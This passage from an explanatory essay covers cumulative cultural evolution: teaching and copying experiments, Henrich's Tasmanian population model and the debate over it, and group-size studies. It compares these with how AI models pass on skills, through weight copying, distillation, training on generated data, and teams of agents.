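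Teaching is less important when a task is easy. In an earlier study by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, people who had teachers made no better paper aeroplanes than people who only watched others or saw finished planes. In a harder task, people used 13 kinds of material to build baskets for carrying rice, and teaching improved the results over successive generations. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* concludes that teaching was useful but not essential even in this task, because people could often work out from a finished basket how to make one.

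### Improvement without understanding

The basket builders had to reason about what would hold rice. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether culture can accumulate when people don't understand what they are copying. Participants could slide four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a sloping rail, then pass their results to the next person in a chain.

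According to CNRS, the French national research agency, two things determine the wheel's speed. It rolls faster if the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher up. Derex and colleagues tested people's understanding by asking which of two wheels would be faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and five differed in the centre of mass.

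The wheels became faster over successive generations, but people's understanding did not improve. Letting people also pass on their theories did not noticeably change the pace. Most of the theories were simple and concerned only one of the two factors. People who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities, so inheriting a wrong explanation can be worse than inheriting none.

Many researchers think this gives individual reasoning too little credit. François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that cumulative technology depends mainly on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another, rather than on special abilities for copying. Miu, Boyd and colleagues (2020) replied in *A theory limited in scope and evidence* that this theory explained too little and lacked supporting data.

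The wheel experiment does not settle the dispute. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin points out that people with an imperfect understanding still understand something. People avoided moving the weights in ways that would have reduced both speed and acceleration, so they were not experimenting at random. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a later study with the same kind of task, which found that understanding helped people improve the wheel.

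*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* notes that participants in these studies had learned some physics at school and worked in a setting very unlike that of an early hunter, who had to find materials, make a bow and poisoned arrows, and track an animal. The results may therefore apply more to educated people in rich countries than to our ancestors.

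Better wheels are unusually easy to select, because every attempt produces a speed that people can compare with the last. When results are this clear, copying what works can make understanding it much less necessary. Copying is less useful when circumstances change, and reasoning may then matter more. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone whose usual materials run out must know why a technique worked before they can adapt it.

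### The cost of copying too well

Perfect copying would preserve a skill for ever but never improve it. Learning accurately also takes time that people could spend trying something new. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, modelled this trade-off with simulated learners who had to find a path through a network. The network had six goals, each further away than the last. The reward for reaching a goal was the square of its distance, so the sixth was worth 36 times as much as the first.

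Learners who explored alone rarely got far. In their first round, 96 percent reached one of the two nearest goals and none reached the furthest two. After 5,000 rounds almost all of them could reach the fourth goal, but few got beyond it even after 40,000. In a separate test, learners were shown a five-step path and followed it once, but only 5.75 percent could then repeat it.

In the main simulations, each generation divided a fixed number of rounds between following its teacher's path and exploring. Cultures improved more with longer teaching when the task was too hard to master alone in the time available, and with more exploration when it was easier. Teaching therefore becomes more valuable as a culture grows more complex.

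The simulations also produced more improvement when teachers sometimes demonstrated a path other than the one they currently rated best. A little variation in what teachers pass on can help pupils find something better.

### How AI systems pass on what they know

A computer can copy an AI model's weights exactly, so f in the formula is 1 and the chain never ends. The copy has the same abilities as the original. Printing already let people copy text almost perfectly, but a book only describes a skill, and each reader may still need years to acquire it.

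However, removing copying errors is a one-time gain. Once almost nothing is lost, progress depends on how often somebody finds an improvement. A thousand identical copies of an AI system initially contain no more knowledge than one copy.

Weights are also useless in a model with a different design, because each weight has meaning only in relation to the others. To pass abilities to a new kind of model, developers have to train it, and some ability may be lost in the process. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger or stronger, model.

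Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named this method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In one experiment, a large network misclassified 67 of 10,000 handwritten digits and a smaller one misclassified 146. When they trained the smaller network to reproduce the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible digit, its errors fell to 74. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone. For instance, they can show that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3.

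Distillation can also be much more effective than trial and error. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using a mathematics competition for American school students. Its R1 model solved 79.8 percent of the problems. A smaller model trained on examples that R1 had helped to produce solved 72.6 percent, while one of the same size that learned by trial and error solved 47 percent. As with human learners, instruction was far more efficient than independent discovery, but the smaller model did not surpass its teacher.

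Some traits pass between models even when developers don't intend them to. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect usually disappeared when the two models did not start from the same model, which fits the idea that similar models can pass on more than different ones.

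### Training on AI-generated data

If each model learns only from the last one's output, errors can accumulate as they do when people pass knowledge along a chain. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

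Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every million sentences a model writes. If the next model trains on a million of those sentences, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. The next model then cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. Shumailov and colleagues called the overall decline across successive models "model collapse".

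The experiment's most severe version replaced all the original text at every step, which developers have no reason to do. Performance declined much less in a version that kept 10 percent of the original data. Many people nonetheless took the experiment as a warning that AI-generated text on the internet would ruin future models.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), in which developers add generated data to what they already have. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Keeping all the earlier data limited it to

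1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however many generations followed. The original data work like a teacher from the first generation who never dies.

Keeping old data prevents collapse, but improvement also requires someone to separate good outputs from bad ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that models trained on generated data could avoid collapse if a checker selected which examples to keep, even when the checker made some mistakes. The wheel builders similarly measured each wheel's speed and copied the faster ones.

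The quality of the checker then becomes the limit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), by Bingji Yi and colleagues, finds that training on checked data can improve a model at first, but that in the long run the model moves towards whatever the checker accepts as correct. A biased checker will therefore pass on its errors.

### New theorems and the limits of transmission

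In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and libraries, are ways for people to use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, people supply the new ideas because they can act on the world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. Large models reorganise and pass on what people have produced. The authors thought that larger models would still not be agents with these abilities, but accepted that some other artificial system might have them one day.

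Large models can produce new knowledge as well as pass it on. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month, presents the proof along with a version that a computer can check. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models could not have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had found it before.

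Farrell and colleagues did suggest that large models might discover connections that no individual had noticed, and the new proofs may partly be examples of this. Another OpenAI proof from October 2026 established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

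That reliance supports the view that large models draw on accumulated culture, but it doesn't show that they can't add to it. Human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors, and in Lewis and Laland's simulations, combining and modifying existing traits contributed much more than inventing new ones. But people posed both problems, so the proofs are better evidence that AI can find new answers than that it can choose worthwhile questions.

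Mathematics is an especially favourable field for AI because a checked proof can be used to train later models without introducing errors. AI systems can therefore both discover new mathematics and pass it on reliably. In fields where results are harder to check, they can still make perfect copies of what they know, but they will find it harder to tell which new ideas are worth copying.

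## Population size in models and real societies

Enquist and colleagues treated a skill as something a person either has or lacks. But people differ in how well they sew coats or make spears, and learners can seek out whoever does it best. The best person in a larger population is likely to be more skilled. Henrich built a mathematical model of this effect in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools when Europeans arrived.

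### Henrich's model

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when sea levels were lower. Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans came, according to Henrich, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. They had lost or never developed bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs, all of which people used on the mainland. Bone tools declined gradually. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

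In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The change in the population's average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z is the average skill, Δz is its change, N is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term α is how far the most likely result of copying falls short of the original, and β measures how much the results vary from one learner to another. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, which Henrich used to describe the learners' results.

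The equation combines a gain and a loss. With this distribution, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the population's mean. The next generation copies that person and on average falls short by α − 0.577β. Skill improves if the gain is larger than the loss, and the two are equal at the critical population

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is eight times β, each learner has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surpassing the person they copy. Skill then declines in populations below the critical size of e^7.423, or about 1,670. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, for this skill and an easier one.

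| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 5) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | +9.4 | +6.4 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people gradually lose the harder skill but go on improving the easier one. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children from that figure, assumed that men and women practised different crafts, and arrived at 800 to 1,000 learners for each craft. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian craft, so the model shows only that such a loss is possible.

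The benefit of a larger population is logarithmic. Doubling the number of learners adds about 0.69β to the change in each generation, and multiplying it by a thousand adds only about 6.9β. This gain accumulates over generations, so a large population could still get far ahead if skills stay equally easy to copy as they improve. If better techniques are harder to copy, progress stops when α/β reaches 0.577 + ln N. A population a thousand times larger could then sustain skills with an α/β only 6.9 higher.

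N is the effective population size, so it can be larger than a single band if neighbouring bands learn from one another. Henrich compared the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego to answer archaeologists who thought that Tasmanians had sensibly given up tools of little use in a cold maritime climate. The Ona and Yahgan lived in a similar or colder climate and also hunted seals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north.

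Henrich also cited a survey of the tools that 23 foraging groups used to get food. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest tools. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. But Arctic groups had the most complex tools on average, and since many of them were small, the environment probably mattered as well.

### What the Tasmanians lost

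Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the Tasmanian evidence does not fit the model. They wrote that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If a shrinking pool of learners loses the most difficult skills first, the skills for making these things should have disappeared before bone points did.

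The two sides even disagree about the tools that survived. Henrich called the canoes crude rafts, useful only for limited transport, and noted that women sometimes swam alongside to pull them. He also connected the simple bone tools to a more important loss. Wear marks on older finds suggest that people used some of them to make warm clothing, so that more complicated craft may have disappeared too.

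Fishing is another uncertain case. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and absent after about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich took as a sign that people had stopped fishing. But the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replied that Tasmanians would then never have developed fishing, which would be just as puzzling as losing it. That would be weaker evidence for his model, though, because it would not show that a skill had declined.

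The contrast with the mainland may also be exaggerated. Henrich wrote that mainland Australians had hundreds of tools that the Tasmanians lacked. *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) traced this claim to Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian total with a rough guess for the mainland rather than a systematic count of one group's tools.

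Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. They said that little in the theory depended on this one example. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves Tasmania as weak support for it, because the loss of bone tools is the only loss both sides accept.

### Whom people copy

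Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, people say they learned most of what they know from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent of the same sex, population size would not affect how skilled people became.

Henrich had already considered this in 2004. If learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

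Δz = p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

When p is 0.1, skill rises or falls a tenth as fast, but the critical population is the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues argued that people learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from others who are clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, report learning mainly from their parents, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. This evidence makes a p of zero implausible. But the equation also assumes that people who look beyond their parents can find the best teacher, which this evidence does not show.

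Another objection was that a population that loses its best craftsmen need not give up the craft. People could practise more, or they could accept slightly worse results, since a net that catches 90 fish a day instead of 100 may still be worth using. Henrich and colleagues answered that many tools fail completely when people forget one part of the technique. A well-shaped bow is useless to someone who can no longer make a bowstring. The model probably fits tools that fail when one part is missing better than it fits tools that still work tolerably when badly made.

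### Islanders, farmers and foragers

Islands offer a better test than the mainland because the sea limits how much people learn from their neighbours. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. According to Ridley, a science writer, Kline and Boyd scored each tool's complexity by counting its parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations, such as Hawaii with 275,000 people, had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool.

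Kline and Boyd also accounted for contact between islands, because a small island that trades often may share the knowledge of a much larger population. Two earlier studies of continental groups found no effect of population size, but Kline and Boyd argued that these studies did not test the theory because they lacked data on contact. Kline and Boyd's own measure was crude, since it recorded contact only as low or high, according to RDocumentation's description of the data. With just ten groups, one or two unusual islands could also change the result considerably.

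Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Larger societies had more tools for producing food, and their tools were more complex. *Tool use as adaptation* describes another study by Collard's team, of hunter-gatherers in North America between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, in which the risk of running out of food predicted the number of tools better than population size did. People who may starve if a hunt fails have a strong reason to make specialised equipment, however few they are.

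Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. Henrich and colleagues objected that several of the negative studies used the same or very similar data, and that one contained no test. They also cited supporting evidence that the count left out, such as findings that larger Polynesian populations gain new words faster and lose old ones more slowly, and that larger cities produce more patents.

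Their main objection was that the negative studies measured the wrong population. Those studies treated the Hupa, Karok and Yurok of northern California as separate cultures, although the three groups traded extensively and used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compared this to counting the kinds of tools in different American cities and finding no connection with city size, which would be unsurprising because Americans everywhere can buy the same tools.

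Even the population figures were unreliable. For 15 groups in western North America, the source used for most of the negative results matched an older review of census figures in only one case. It listed 360 people for the North Foothill Yokuts, while the older review listed 3,900. That discrepancy changes ln N in the model by 2.4, and the source's full range across the 15 groups, from 170 to 4,000 people, spans only 3.2. Errors of this size could easily hide a real effect.

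This is a strong reply to the negative studies, but it makes the theory difficult to refute. If researchers cannot measure how many people share knowledge, supporters can explain away any result they dislike. The positive results could instead be due to specialisation, because large societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also farms and builds houses, so tools could become more complex as population grows even if nobody benefits from having more people to copy. Neither of the two positive studies accounted for specialisation.

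Archaeologists have also tried to test the theory by following populations through time. In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended Henrich's model to many groups that exchange migrants, and found that migration has the same effect as a larger population. They argued that art, musical instruments and better hunting weapons appeared in different regions once population density was high enough. But later genetic estimates, cited in Collard and colleagues' review, suggest that these things arrived in Europe at the start of a long period of unusually low population. Such estimates are indirect evidence, because they reflect how many ancestors left descendants, not how many people shared ideas.

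### Skills with many interacting parts

The equation describes skill with a single number, but in many crafts a change to one part affects how well the others work. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, simulated skills of this kind. Each skill was a list of steps, and a person could do each step in one of two ways. A step's contribution to success depended on how the person did it and on how they did a certain number of other steps. The larger that number, the more complex the skill.

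The researchers compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. Each learner chose a teacher from the previous generation, with better performers more likely to be chosen, then copied the teacher's steps with occasional errors. For simple skills, the larger population improved more. As skills became more intricate, its advantage in average performance shrank. When 500 learners no longer did significantly better than 10, the researchers tried populations of up to 10,000, which did no better either.

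The larger population still tended to have the best individual performer, but its other members often failed to benefit. One reason was that the best performers of intricate skills did not stand out much, so learners often copied someone worse. Another was that intricate skills were fragile, since a single copying error can ruin the whole performance when every step affects all the others.

Querbes and colleagues then let every learner identify and copy the best performer. With this change, the larger population kept its advantage at much higher levels of intricacy, unless copying errors were very common. A larger population therefore helps most when learners can tell who is best. People may do better than the simulated learners, which changed their methods only by accident. Someone who understands how the parts of a bow work together can change several parts at once.

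### If N counted AI systems

Suppose N is the number of running instances of an AI model. If the instances are identical, α and β are both zero, and the equation gives no improvement however many instances there are. Henrich's learners improve only because their attempts to copy sometimes turn out better than the original. AI systems would need another source of variation, such as having each instance try a different approach to a problem.

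AI systems could also keep their improvements without the losses that small human populations suffer. A human population cannot go back to the technique of a master who died without a good pupil, but a developer can store the best version of an AI system and discard every attempt that turns out worse. In the earlier example with α/β = 8, a hundred human learners lose 2.8β of skill per generation. If each of a hundred AI instances had the same 1 in 3,000 chance of improving on the stored version, about one round of attempts in 30 would produce an improvement, and no skill would be lost in the others. The critical population would no longer matter, because even a small group could make slow progress.

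More instances would still bring diminishing returns. Under Henrich's assumptions, the best of a million attempts is on average only 6.9β better than the best of a thousand. Even that gain requires independent attempts, and instances of the same model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. If a million instances produce only a thousand different approaches, they are no better than a thousand independent ones. Instances that never share their results also don't add to the effective population.

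Someone or something must also recognise the best attempt. The simulation by Querbes and colleagues suggests that adding AI instances might achieve little where results are harder to judge than a mathematical proof.

The equation gives the change per generation but not the length of a generation. For people it is 20 years or more, while AI systems might complete a round of attempts in a week, or about a thousand rounds in 20 years. Making each round ten times shorter multiplies the rate of progress by ten, whereas using ten times as many instances adds only 2.3β per round. If the model is roughly right, how fast AI systems can test ideas matters more than how many are running.

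But the logarithm is a result of Henrich's assumptions, especially about how likely very good results are, and not a general law. If a few research attempts are thousands of times more valuable than the rest, the value of the best one could rise much faster with the number of attempts. Ideas can also combine. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models separate populations that invent things and then exchange them, and finds that the number of cultural traits grows as a power of population size. If it grew with the square, a population a thousand times larger would have a million times as many traits.

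## Experiments on group size and what they say about many copies of an AI

Psychologists can randomly assign people to smaller and larger groups and give them all the same task, whereas archaeologists can't rerun Tasmania's history with a larger population. These experiments test an assumption of the logarithmic model of population size, that people who can see more examples learn more from them. They are a poor guide to what happens to a whole society, because the groups are tiny and the experiments last only minutes or hours.

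### Where larger groups did better

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants could see how well the others had scored and copy one person's design. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports that arrowheads, the easier task, improved over time only in the groups of 8 and 16. Those groups kept their nets only as good as before, while the smaller groups' nets got worse.

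Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, compared chains of learners with one person per generation to chains with five. The tasks were drawing a symbol with complicated graphics software and tying a difficult knot. Each generation learned from the previous one's instructions, finished work or videos. According to Whiten and colleagues, after ten generations everyone in the five-person condition was more skilled than the best person in the one-person condition. Learners with five people to choose from relied most on the best of them, as Henrich's model assumes, but also learned something from the next three most skilled.

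Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether learners can also gain by combining what several people know. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each on a 100-piece jigsaw, without a picture of the finished puzzle. The students formed ten chains of four generations. In half of the chains, each student could see one unfinished puzzle from the previous generation, and in the other half, each could see three. The number of connected pieces rose over the generations only in the chains where students saw three puzzles.

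Jigsaws suit this kind of learning well because pieces from different people's puzzles always fit together. If three people each connect a random 40 of the 100 pieces, they will have connected about 78 different pieces between them. But a jigsaw has only one solution, which somebody has already designed, so the experiment tests how people pool information rather than how they invent things.

### Where they did not

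Caldwell and Millen (2010) had people make paper planes after watching one, two or three others make theirs. Planes did not improve faster when people had more examples. But everyone had the same total time to look, so people with three examples had less time for each.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues repeated the experiment with 543 students and gave them the same average time per plane in every condition. Some students saw all the planes that one, two or four people in the previous generation had made, then built one of their own. Others worked alone and built eight planes in a row. The table shows how much further the planes flew in the eighth generation, or on the eighth attempt, than in the first.

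| Planes each student could learn from | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| Only their own | +1.38 m |
| One other person's | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's | −0.23 m |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, so larger groups showed no clear improvement. They started ahead because the best of four first attempts usually flew further than a single first attempt. But students who had more planes to look at copied them less faithfully. Fay and colleagues suspect that these students had too much to remember. People can hold about four items in mind at once, and each plane takes up at least three: what it looks like, how far it flew and how to fold it.

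This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which would make them harder to copy. The result for students who worked alone also needs care, because they had eight tries at building a plane and everyone else had one.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that people in the successful experiments could ignore most of the group. In the arrowhead study, they could use the scores to pick the best design and never see the others. Fay's students had to look at every plane. They could evidently tell which planes were good, because they copied the better ones more closely in groups of every size. Seeing who has succeeded may therefore be of limited use to people who must also look at all the failures.

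Fay and colleagues cite several experiments with invented languages that support this idea. In these experiments, larger populations did better when people talked in pairs. Each person had to judge only one new word or sign at a time, and good ones still spread through the whole population.

The effect of group size also depends on the task. Someone who combines the wings of one paper plane with the nose of another may get a plane that flies worse than either. Nets and knots are also hard to combine, but people could do well by copying the best one. A larger group seems to help if its members can combine what they see or easily find the best example, and the students with paper planes could do neither very well.

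Task difficulty may also explain part of the difference. People improved their planes as much alone as when they learned from one other person, so they had little need of a teacher. In the net task, small groups were losing what they already knew, and a larger group gave a good design more chances to survive. This fits Henrich's model, in which a harder skill needs a larger population. But nobody has varied task difficulty, how demanding it is to attend to others, and the visibility of success together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

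### Keeping different solutions alive

In all these experiments, people could learn from everyone in the previous generation or in their own group. Derex and Boyd (*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, 2016) asked whether a group might do better if its members saw less of one another's work. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus.

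Students began with six ingredients and combined three at a time. One combination produced a new ingredient, A1, and another produced B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. Each step gave a better remedy, but nobody could get beyond the third step without both A3 and B3.

In half of the groups, students saw everyone's remedy after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs. Students in these pairs normally saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th attempt on, they occasionally moved between pairs.

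| Share of groups that found | Everyone connected | Three pairs with occasional visits |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When one student found a better ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, so all six were soon following the same path. They typically found their best remedy after about 35 attempts and then got stuck, because starting over on the other path would have meant worse results for a while. The separate pairs often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when they met.

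Separation did not always work. In three of the 12 groups of pairs, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In two others, pairs on different paths met too early, and the less successful ones abandoned theirs.

Derex and Boyd acknowledge that their task made learning unusually easy. An isolated pair of real craftspeople might lose a skill altogether, so the best level of contact outside the laboratory is probably somewhere between isolation and full connection. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which better-connected groups did better on a difficult problem. Participants in that study searched a map and could jump between any two points, so they never had to give up one line of work to try another. Partial separation is therefore most useful when early choices restrict later ones, as they often do in technology.

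Real societies may have been close to this best level. Whiten and colleagues describe a simulation of the remedy task that used the social networks of Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, who live in families within camps and visit other camps. These networks produced more innovation than fully connected ones of the same size. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues more generally that more contact, more accurate copying and more diverse ideas can each either help or harm innovation.

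### Copying skills without schooling

Yudkowsky used a chess match to argue that human groups waste most of their brainpower. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played against a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and another master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

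The World Team played far better together than its members could have alone, but its thousands of players still lost to one person. Yudkowsky blamed this partly on people's inability to copy skills. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, and the strong players couldn't transfer their ability to them. Nor could one player analyse a position, pass on that exact state of mind to a hundred others, and have each explore a slightly different continuation.

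Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the match, and so knew what his opponents were thinking. Yudkowsky accepted that this substantially reduced the value of the evidence. A majority vote is also a poor way to use 5,000 people, because it gives a beginner as much say as a master.

There is better evidence for how much human groups lose by having to teach each newcomer. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 570 students combined virtual materials into tools and used the tools to build totem poles. Some students worked in chains of four. Each received the previous student's recipes but had to make the tools again before inventing anything new. Others came back for four sessions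 and received their own earlier recipes.

By the fourth 25-minute session, students in the chains were spending an average of 8.7 minutes remaking what they had inherited. Returning students had more to remake but needed only 3.2 minutes because they had practised. This left them more time to invent, and they scored much higher. Copying an AI model removes most of the extra time that newcomers need, because a new copy starts out like a returning student in anything the model learned in training. The copies also start with the same skills, so there are no beginners to outvote the experts.

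Copying does not prevent people or machines from duplicating work. Derex and Edmiston's team also tested groups of two and four students who worked at the same time. The chance that a student's attempt was one nobody else in the group had already made was 45 percent in pairs and 34 percent in groups of four. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, doubling the group from two to four produces only about 50 percent more new combinations. Students in the larger groups also spent more time checking on one another. Copies of an AI could duplicate even more work because they all start with the same knowledge.

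### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to what it finds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when several agents do better than one. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. Each team of agents had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

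| Arrangement | Average success rate | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| A coordinator and direct exchanges between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Teams gained almost nothing on average, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, agents with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent, because one could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though both tasks took almost no time, and then used up its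 budget on messages about them.

These messages multiply quickly. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team of n agents needs is roughly

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 51 turns for five agents and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the number of turns. With a fixed budget, that leaves each agent less for thinking. The formula is based mostly on teams of up to four agents, but a separate test went up to nine. In that test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it had a coordinator, stopped gaining much at around five.

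Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Teams could therefore become less useful as models improve, although better models are also used for harder tasks. The threshold is uncertain because it comes from only six sets of tasks.

This is a strict test because the budget was fixed, whereas a company that runs more copies of a model can also buy more computing power for them. A team may also finish sooner, even if its answer is no better. The independent agents were at a particular disadvantage because the system put their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, as if the students in the arrowhead experiment had copied everyone's design at once without seeing the scores. Independent attempts should be much more useful where a test can pick out the best answer.

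Newer work also finds an optimum at a modest size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more as teams grew beyond that. This optimum is for token use, so larger teams might still have built better applications. The results of both studies also depend on how the agents exchange information. People designed these arrangements, and better ones could move the optimum, much as dividing six students into pairs did.

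### How alike the copies are

The value of extra copies also depends on whether they have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that a model tends to repeat its own answers, that different models give similar ones, and that developers would have to change how they train models to fix this.

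Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed much of this. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one very common metaphor and many rare ones instead of two clusters. The common one, the river, appeared in 80.5 percent of answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it made models look more alike than most topics would.

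They also objected that Jiang's team had measured similarity by comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be very different. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20 and 32 percent of them counted as highly similar by the original standard. But the original study's pairs met that standard two to three times as often, so some real similarity remained. Nobody had collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether models are more alike than humans are.

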